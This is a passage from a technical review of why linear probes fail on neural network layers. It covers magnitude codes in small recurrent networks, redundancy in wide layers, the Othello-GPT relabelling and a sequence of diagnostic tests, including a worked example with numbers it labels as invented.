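The clearest evidence that narrow networks learn nonlinear codes comes from the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps everything it needs in a state vector of fixed size. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by

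h_t = (1 − z_t)⊙h_{t−1} + z_t⊙u_t

where u_t is the new content, z_t holds a gate between 0 and 1 for each unit, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors unit by unit. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. During the repetition, each output symbol came back as the next input.

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, or set of directions, in the state. To test this, they swapped coordinates between sequences using a version of Distributed Alignment Search that also learns which coordinates belong to which position. They counted a swap as successful only if the network's whole output changed as predicted. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table compares these results with those of a magnitude-based edit and three probes on the final state.

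| Units in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude-based edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
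| Ordinary nonlinear probe | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude-based probe | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units close abruptly at different positions, and each unit keeps what it held at that moment. In the 64-unit network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the same units at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off the symbol stored at the largest scale to get at the next one.

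A version with a single number shows why linear probes have trouble. Let each symbol be +1 or −1, and store two of them as

h = first + 0.4 × second

| First symbol | Second symbol | h |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The sign of h gives the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol leaves ±0.4, whose sign gives the second. A logistic probe classifies the first symbol perfectly, but a probe for the second puts its threshold at 0 and gets exactly half the cases right. Because the class means differ here (0.4 and −0.4), the second probe's loss falls from the chance level of 0.69 to 0.62, but its accuracy doesn't improve. As h increases, the second symbol switches back and forth, like the second digit of a growing number.

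The same method works for longer sequences if each symbol is less than half as large as the one before. With a ratio γ, the later symbols add up to at most γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only when γ is below ½. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with γ = 0.4 that learned the task perfectly.

To test the idea on the trained networks, they changed the symbol at position j by adding a scaled difference of two learned symbol vectors to the state:

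h′ = h + s_j⊙(e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

This worked in 83% and 87% of cases in the two smallest networks, where swapping subspaces failed completely. With γ and β fixed at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the success rate was only 21%.

The formula allows far less freedom than the unrestricted nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues warned about. But the edit also worked in 94% of cases at 1,024 units, where each position has its own linear subspace. The formula gives every unit its own decay rate, so the edit can reproduce the effect of gates that close at different times. The edit's success is therefore compatible with both magnitude coding and separate linear subspaces. The case for magnitude coding in the small networks depends on the failure of the linear swaps and the gradual closing of the gates.

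We also can't infer a probe's accuracy from how often swaps succeed. At 256 units, the one-position swap worked in 18% of cases, while a linear probe scored 89%. A swap has to replace everything the network uses for a symbol and leave the rest alone, and on average it changed half the positions at once, whereas a probe only needs some direction that reveals each symbol. The pair swaps worked in 97% of cases at that size, so the network seems to store neighbouring symbols together, in a form that a linear probe can still read.

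The probe scores appear to count a sequence as correct only if every symbol is right, so a score of 1% is not necessarily close to chance for a single symbol. If a probe identified each of six symbols correctly half the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole sequence right only 1.6% of the time, even though chance for one symbol is 1 in 30. In a magnitude code, even a linear probe should easily read the symbol with the largest magnitude.

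The ordinary nonlinear probe scored 4% at 64 units, while the probe designed to extract one symbol after another scored 97%. Even when researchers use a series of increasingly complex probes, a nonlinear probe can miss information that is present if decoding it requires a procedure that the probe doesn't easily learn.

### Width is not the whole cause

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use magnitudes because they have too few channels to give every combination of symbol and position its own direction. With 30 symbols and nine positions, that would take 270 directions, many more than the 64 channels available. With magnitudes, the network needs to distinguish only 30 directions at different scales.

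But 64 units are enough for a largely linear code that a linear probe can read. The control networks were GRUs that did not get their own outputs back during the repetition, so they couldn't peel off symbols in the same way. At 64 units, they repeated the sequences with 100% accuracy, and a linear probe scored 89%. The numbers of units and probe inputs were the same as before, and only the feedback had changed. Having few units therefore seems to favour a magnitude code only when the rest of the network can decode one. At 48 units, the networks without feedback did less well, so the magnitude code may have an advantage when there are very few units.

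*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. It examines a recurrent network with 128 units that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. The network's designers had chosen the smallest one that could repeat all 30,000 training words. The network's state changed most when it read the first phoneme of a word and changed less for later phonemes, as a magnitude code predicts. But the direction of the change also depended on position. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

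They then edited the state to replace one phoneme. The target was either an invented word or a real one:

| Edit | Invented word | Real word |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, one subspace per position | 0% | 10% |
| Swap, one subspace per two positions | 17% | 23% |
| Magnitude | 63% | 90% |
| Magnitude and rotation | 72% | 93% |

Rotation helped most from the fourth phoneme onward, where the magnitudes are small and close together. Momeni and colleagues argue that extra flexibility can't explain the gain, because the edit with rotation had fewer parameters than the original magnitude edit. Adding the same rotation to that original edit lowered its success from 65% to 62%.

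The study confirms magnitude coding in another type of recurrent network and on more natural data, but magnitude is only part of the code there. It covers a single network, so it doesn't test the effect of width. The rotation suggests how the two kinds of code might be related. If the angle between positions grew to 90°, each position would have its own directions and linear swaps would work. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle grows in larger networks.

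McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small GRU networks to reverse lists of letters. They could replace a network's state with a sum of vectors, one for each letter in its position, with little or no change in behaviour. A magnitude code is also a sum of this kind, in which the vector for a letter at position j is γ^j times the letter's own vector. A linear operation can extract each letter if and only if the vectors that stand for the positions are linearly independent, and in a magnitude code they are all multiples of one another. The additive structure is therefore compatible with both a magnitude code and a code from which a linear operation can extract each letter.

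Some evidence also suggests that width can matter very little. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares recurrent networks with 16 to 256 units that learned to predict walks on a grid, and reports that their hidden states have essentially the same form at every size. The comparison used averaged activations, which could hide some differences. Space may be scarce in the repetition task because the network must store a long list of arbitrary items, which grid walks don't require.

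### What wide layers have to spare

Image classifiers often have far more units than a linear probe needs. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, trained linear probes on random subsets of the units in the last hidden layer of networks that had learned ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, a random 20% of the 2,048 units came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their figures also give the approximate number of random units that a probe needs to reach 90% of the whole layer's accuracy:

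| Network | Units in the layer | Needed for CIFAR-10 | Needed for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 | 192 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 | 256 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 |

On CIFAR-10, a probe needed one or two hundred units to come close to its full accuracy in every network, although the widest layer had more than ten times as many units as the narrowest. Probes needed more units on the harder dataset. Vedant Nanda and colleagues also retrained the ResNet-50 with narrower final layers, down to 8 units, and the redundancy gradually disappeared. With 8 units, a probe needed over 90% of the layer to come close to its full accuracy.

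A probe on a few dozen channels may therefore lack inputs that a wide layer has many copies of. Many units in these networks repeat information that others already carry, unlike the weak cues with independent noise, where every additional unit kept improving the score.

The tunnel effect, in which the classes become linearly readable well before the end of a network, also relates to spare capacity. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the classes became readable at about the fourth layer of a fully connected network however deep they made it, so additional layers only lengthened the tunnel. Changing the width had a less regular effect. Cutting the channels to a quarter delayed the 95% point slightly in the networks mentioned earlier, and by four layers in ResNet-34. Doubling the channels never moved that point earlier than at the normal width, and in ResNet-34 it also delayed it by four layers.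 In a standard ResNet-18, a quarter of the channels still leaves 16 in the first stage and 128 in the last, so we can't tell from these experiments what happens with 4 or 8.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, challenged the idea that tunnels come mainly from having too many parameters. They trained 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes, and found that the number of parameters per training image played a minor role. More classes, larger images and altered copies of the training images all weakened the tunnel. However, they measured the tunnel's strength differently, by how much accuracy on other datasets fell in the later layers. In one of their VGG networks, that accuracy started falling after layer 9, but probes on the network's own classes didn't reach 95% of the final accuracy until layer 14.

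Harun and colleagues pooled every layer before probing it, which usually gives early probes the fewest inputs, as in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 experiment. The classes may therefore have become linearly readable at a later layer than they would have with flattened maps.

### Separating the network's width from the probe's

Suppose a network with 8 channels in some layer classifies well, but a linear probe on that layer scores 55%, while a probe on the same layer of a 512-channel network scores 90%. The wider network may have learned a more linear code, or its probe may score higher only because it has 64 times as many inputs.

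Projecting the wide layer down to 8 numbers can help show whether the narrow network's probe scores low because it has too few inputs or because the network arranges the classes differently. The wide network stays unchanged, and a fixed linear map reduces its 512 channels to 8 before we train the probe. If the probe's accuracy falls to about 55%, having too few inputs could explain the narrow network's result. If it stays near 90%, 8 inputs are enough for a linear probe on the wide network's features, so the narrow network must have arranged the classes differently. An accuracy in between suggests that both effects contribute.

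The result depends on how we choose the 8 numbers. The earlier layer of 1,024 weak cues with independent noise gives very different answers:

| What the probe receives | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | 94.5% |
| 8 random units | 56% |
| 8 random projections | about 56% |
| The 8 directions of greatest variance | 94.5% |
| One direction chosen using the labels | 94.5% |

The directions of greatest variance do so well because the class difference is the largest source of variation in this layer. In a real layer, the largest source might be lighting or background, and these directions could then miss the class difference.

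A projection chosen using the labels would defeat the purpose. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so a linear probe for K classes uses at most K − 1 directions. With ten classes, nine suitably chosen numbers always preserve everything the probe could use from the wide layer, and with two classes one number is enough. Choosing these numbers with the labels amounts to training the probe on the full layer while making it appear smaller.

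Random units and random projections avoid this, but Vedant Nanda and colleagues found that, in trained networks, random units gave clearly better probes than random projections of the same size. Random units did about as well as the directions of greatest variance once the subset exceeded 20% of the layer, and worse below that. Eight channels out of 512 are less than 2%, so the choice of method could matter a great deal. It is safer to try several methods, repeat the random ones many times and look at the spread of the scores.

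For convolutional layers, the comparison must also pool both networks' feature maps or flatten both. Pooling a narrow layer with 8 channels and an 8×8 map gives the probe 8 inputs, while flattening it gives 512. If flattening alone raises the narrow layer's probe score, the layer had enough channels to hold the class information, but the gain could come from the extra inputs or from the positional information that pooling removed.

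## Telling the explanations apart in a given network

A near-chance score can come from a faulty probe, so it makes sense to rule that out first. Running the network's own head as a probe checks most of the procedure at once. Changing the probe's input, the type of probe and the network's width then helps distinguish the other explanations.

### How a probe can fail on a readable layer

Strong regularisation can make a probe miss a class difference when the activations are small. Suppose an activation is +0.01 in class 1 and −0.01 in class 0, and 60% of the examples belong to class 1. A logistic probe with the penalty 0.005w² has a fitted weight w of about 0.48, so the activation moves the score by only 0.005 in either direction. The unpenalised constant is about 0.405, reflecting the class proportions, so every score is positive and the probe predicts class 1 for every example. If we multiply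 the activations by 100 and keep the same penalty, the fitted weight is about 3.3 and the probe classifies every example correctly.

Scaling each activation to a variance of 1 and choosing the penalty by cross-validation usually prevents this. The same fault occurred in the example described earlier, where a fixed penalty made an untrained image model look worse than it was.

Removing the penalty causes a different problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that unregularised least-squares probes predicted their targets well but found directions that the network didn't use. In a toy transformer, this happened even when the probe's training data covered every possible input. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave largely faithful directions when the researchers chose the penalty by testing edits to the activations. This problem matters for claims about what a network uses,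 but it can't explain a near-chance score because the probe's accuracy stays high.

Training a probe on too few examples can bring its accuracy close to chance. Consider the layer described earlier, which has 1,024 weak cues with independent noise. Suppose a probe weights each activation by the difference between its class means, and the midpoint between the classes is known. After n training examples, its accuracy is about Φ(1.6/√(1 + 400/n)), where the term 400/n comes from errors in the estimated weights. This gives roughly 70% with 50 examples and 91% with 1,000, compared with 94.5% for the best possible probe.

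Unregularised least squares does worse because it also has to estimate how the activations vary together. With n > 1,024 examples, the error in that estimate multiplies the number inside Φ by about √(1 − 1,024/n). With 1,100 examples, its accuracy is about 64%, compared with 91% for the simpler probe. A ridge penalty closes much of this gap by pulling the weights towards the difference between the class means.

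Comparing a probe's training and test accuracy can reveal overfitting. In Belcher's VGG networks, linear probes on flattened maps quickly approached 100% training accuracy, even with 200 classes, but their test accuracy was far lower. The gap was much smaller for pooled probes. Alain and Bengio limited overfitting on MNIST by using 10,000 validation examples to decide when to stop training each probe.

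When classes are unbalanced, a probe can extract much information and still barely beat chance accuracy. Suppose 5% of examples belong to class 1, and a single activation has a mean of +1 in that class and −1 in class 0, with a variance of 1 in each. The most accurate threshold gives 96.0% accuracy, only one point better than always answering "class 0". But the AUC is 0.92, and a threshold of zero gives a balanced accuracy of 84%.

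Raw accuracies are also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) rescales them as

a′ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the accuracy and c is chance, and sets negative results to zero. An accuracy of 60% on two balanced classes and one of 36% on five both become 0.2.

A probe can also score low because it reads from the wrong place. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) describes a transformer that receives an image as a sequence of patches, with linear probes on the last position only. On MNIST, the probe scored 15.0% before the first block, while a linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 91.6%. Before the first block, no information has moved between positions, so the last vector can describe only its own patch, and its low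 score shouldn't be applied to the whole layer. After two blocks, the probe reached 87.3%.

### Running the network's own head as the probe

To use the head as a check, we save its input h for every test example, load its weights V and constants c into the probing code, and compute Vh + c. The result should match the network's predictions on every example, apart from rounding.

If the probing code first standardises the activations, subtracting a mean m_j from activation j and dividing by s_j, the weight V_kj needs to become V_kj·s_j, and the constant for class k needs to increase by Σ_j V_kj·m_j.

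If the predictions don't match, the procedure has an error. The code may have saved the activations before a normalisation step, left dropout on, or paired the activations with the wrong labels. If the network pools before its head, we can also apply the head at every position and average the scores. This should give the same answer as pooling first, by the tied-weights result that Karjauv uses.

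If the head's weights classify accurately but a newly trained probe scores near chance on the same vectors, the problem is in the probe's training. Starting the probe from the head's weights can help locate it. If the probe's accuracy then collapses only when the penalty is on, the penalty is too strong. If its test accuracy falls while its training accuracy rises, the probe is overfitting.

A properly trained probe should come close to the network's accuracy. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) reports this comparison on CIFAR-10 for networks made by averaging copies that different clients had trained on their own data. When all clients had similar data, the network scored 68.3% and a new probe on its head input scored 68.5%. When the clients' data differed most, the network's accuracy was 25.2 points lower, but the probe's was only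 3.8 lower. The head caused most of the network's drop, since the layer before it still separated the classes fairly well.

Even a carefully selected probe can miss a good solution. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks, each with a layer that had to represent more features than it had units. Their linear probes could represent each network's own decoder exactly. But in every network trained with a fourth-power loss and above a certain width, the selected probe did worse than that decoder on the same validation measure used to select the probe. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as a test of probe fitting, not of what a linear map can do.

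The head's weights don't fit earlier layers, but running all the later layers on an earlier layer's saved activations provides the same check. This should reproduce the network's predictions. If it does, the saved activations are complete and have the right labels. This check doesn't test how well a linear probe trains on that layer, where the number and scale of the activations may be quite different.

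### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

A sound probe can still fail if its labels don't match the variable the network stores. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per position. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap in a line. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

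They then trained probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so its success depended on the network's training. Li and colleagues also used the probe to edit the activations, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

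Nanda found a simpler explanation in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, after noticing a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reverse pattern on even moves. The network predicts moves for both players, so what matters for the next move is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), relabelled the tiles as "mine", "yours" and "empty". Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the old colour-based labels.

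The failure has the same form as XOR. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m·s, where +1 means black. If m and s vary independently, black and white discs have the same average value of m, so a linear probe can't tell them apart even if m lies along a single direction. Nanda suspects the nonlinear probe extracted m and s and combined them. A linear probe trained only on odd or only on even moves was nearly perfect, because s is constant within each group.

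This also explains why the score for the old labels was as high as 75%. About 47% of the tiles are empty, and the list of moves makes it easy to tell which ones. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of the time. Most of the 75% may therefore come from empty tiles, with the colours close to chance. This would also explain how Li and colleagues got 71–73% from linear probes on an untrained network. Their probes on the trained network reached almost 80%, so some colour information was probably linearly readable.

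Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network. A probe could score higher by always predicting "empty", so theirs was probably poorly trained.

The new labels also worked for editing. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations cut the average number of errors in the predicted set of legal moves from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from more complicated nonlinear edits. The network therefore uses these directions, but a good probe score doesn't always mean that a network uses what the probe finds. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got nearly the same probe accuracies in an eight-layer network, but their edits had no effect in its last two layers, where the probes were most accurate. They also trained a network with one layer and one attention head that chose legal moves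 about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board state from its activations, but editing that state didn't change its moves.

A layer can encode one variable linearly and a closely related one nonlinearly. When only the nonlinear probe succeeds, splitting the examples by other known variables and training a linear probe within each group can help explain why. If those probes succeed, the label probably combines the grouping variable with something the layer encodes linearly. When the probe's labels are the classifier's own classes, they are correct by definition, but an early layer may still store an intermediate variable from which later layers compute the class.

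### A sequence of tests

Once the head and tail checks pass, the remaining tests vary one thing at a time. It is most useful to start by training four probes on the same layer, one for each combination of pooled or flattened input and linear or nonlinear probe. All four need to use the same training and test images, and each needs to be tuned separately.

If flattening the feature map raises the linear probe's score, the earlier probe lost useful information by giving every position the same weights. For large layers, averages over blocks or regions can replace the flattened map. For example, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* adds region averages to averages over the whole map for questions about position and orientation.

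If only the nonlinear probe improves, the layer probably encodes the class nonlinearly. Control tasks can help detect whether the probe is memorising. If stronger probes don't help, the linear readout is probably not the main problem. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) describes a case where a linear probe on the frozen image model DINOv3 estimated physical quantities much less accurately for intense cases than for moderate ones. A two-layer network and a small transformer had the same weakness, which suggests that DINOv3's features represent the intense cases poorly. DINOv3 had not learned to predict those quantities. In an accurate classifier, the later layers use the class information, so it must be present, and the same result would point to information lost before it reached the probe or to a badly trained probe.

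The next step is to run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, which shows how much of their accuracy depends on training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes on a trained molecule-building network predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for an untrained copy. Training a new head on the untrained copy's random hidden layers, as in the frozen-layer experiments, shows whether the head alone could have produced most of the network's accuracy.

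*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* shows, in a simulation with two hidden variables, that a linear readout of random features improves steadily with width and becomes nearly perfect at about 100 units. The readout's accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish trained networks from random ones beyond very small widths. Predicting the activations from the variables does distinguish them at every width, because the two variables account for most of the variation in the trained network's activations, while random features also vary in many other ways.

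Finally, we can train the network at several widths and reduce the wider layers to the size of the narrowest one before probing. Training each width several times shows how much the scores vary by chance.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if a pooled linear probe on an earlier layer starts near chance:

| Explanation | New linear probe on the head input | Flattened map | Nonlinear probe | Head trained on random layers | Wide layer reduced to the narrow size |
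|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear encoding | Matches the network | Little change | Large rise | Usually far below the network | Higher if the wide layer's code is more linear |
| The head adds up weak cues | Matches, given enough examples | Rises as the probe receives more of the layer | Little change | Close to the network if the hidden layers learned little | Usually stays low |
| Pooling removed positions | Matches | Large rise | Little change | No clear prediction | Usually stays low if pooled |
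| Too few channels | Matches | Rises if the probe lacked inputs | Rises if the narrow code is nonlinear | No clear prediction | Low if the probe lacked inputs, higher if the codes differ |
| Faulty probe | May fail | No clear prediction | May also fail | May be misleadingly low | Depends on scaling, penalty and sample size |

Several explanations can hold at once. For example, a layer may encode the class through a nonlinear combination of features at particular positions, so neither flattening the activations nor using a nonlinear probe would be enough alone to recover it.

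### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A small convolutional network sorts images into two balanced classes and gets 94% of 2,000 test images right. It has three convolutional layers with 8, 8 and 64 channels, each followed by a ReLU, then global average pooling and a linear head. The second layer outputs an 8×8 grid, and a pooled linear probe on it scores 53%. That is 3 points above chance, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so the signal is probably real but far too weak to account for the network's accuracy.

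A faulty probe is unlikely in this network. The head's own weights reproduce all the network's predictions, and a new linear probe on the head input scores 93.7%. Passing the saved second-layer activations through the third layer, pooling and the head also reproduces the predictions. The second-layer probe stays between 52% and 54% even with standardised activations, a tuned penalty and 8,000 training images instead of 1,000.

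The four probes on the second layer give:

| Input | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 8 numbers | 53% | 58% |
| Flattened, 512 numbers | 71% | 92% |

Flattening alone adds 18 points and a nonlinear probe alone adds 5, but together they add 39. If we had flattened first, we would have credited 18 points to position and 21 to nonlinearity; if we had changed the probe first, we would have credited 34 to position and 5 to nonlinearity. The remaining 16 points require both changes, so there is no single correct way to divide them between position and nonlinearity.

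We train linear probes on random subsets of the flattened map to look for weak cues. The probes score 58% with 64 activations, 61% with 128, 65% with 256 and 71% with all 512. Independent weak cues would produce almost exactly this curve, so the layer seems to hold weak linear cues as well as a nonlinear code.

On an untrained copy, the flattened nonlinear probe scores 66%, and a head trained on the random hidden layers scores 62%. Most of the network's advantage over chance therefore depends on training the hidden layers, so the head can't be the main explanation.

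We then retrain the network with 64 channels in the second layer. Its accuracy is 95%, and a pooled linear probe on the wider layer scores 78%. After we reduce that layer to 8 numbers in several ways, the probe scores between 59% and 66%. Of the 25-point gain over the narrow layer, 12 to 19 points therefore depend on the probe having more inputs. The other 6 to 13 points seem to come from the wider network arranging the classes differently. If five more narrow networks all score between 51% and 55%, variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the difference.

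As a last test, we shuffle the positions within each image's second-layer map, moving all 8 channels together, and run the tail on the result. The network's accuracy drops to 56%, even though shuffling doesn't change the pooled values. This suggests that the tail uses the arrangement of the features, but the shuffled maps are also unlike anything the tail received in training.

In this example, the pooled linear probe fails mainly because the class depends on a nonlinear combination of features and their positions. The small number of channels makes the failure worse.

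### Published comparisons

No published study appears to have tested all these explanations in one small network. Belcher's study comes closest, comparing pooled with flattened inputs and linear with nonlinear probes in the same four VGG networks. On CIFAR-10, pooling lowered the linear probes' accuracy by about 5 to 10 points at the end of the network and by more in earlier layers. On Tiny ImageNet, it made almost no difference. When nonlinear probes on the flattened maps were able to learn, they did little better than linear ones.

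These results don't support nonlinear encoding as a major factor in those networks, but the evidence has gaps. Some of the nonlinear probes stayed at chance, including nearly all the pooled ones on Tiny ImageNet, though those had only 256 hidden units. The layers had also learned their features from ImageNet rather than from the datasets Belcher trained the probes on, and the study didn't vary the number of channels.

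Other studies cover parts of the sequence. Csordás and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear codes across six widths, but in recurrent networks that repeat sequences, which have no spatial pooling. Nadaf compared increasingly powerful readouts in large language models. Richter and colleagues varied the width of convolutional networks in some experiments and trained layer probes in others. On ten ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18 with half the usual channels did slightly better than the full version, while one with an eighth of them did poorly. Anyone comparing widths therefore also has to check that the narrowest network is still accurate, since low probe accuracy needs no special explanation when the network itself classifies poorly.
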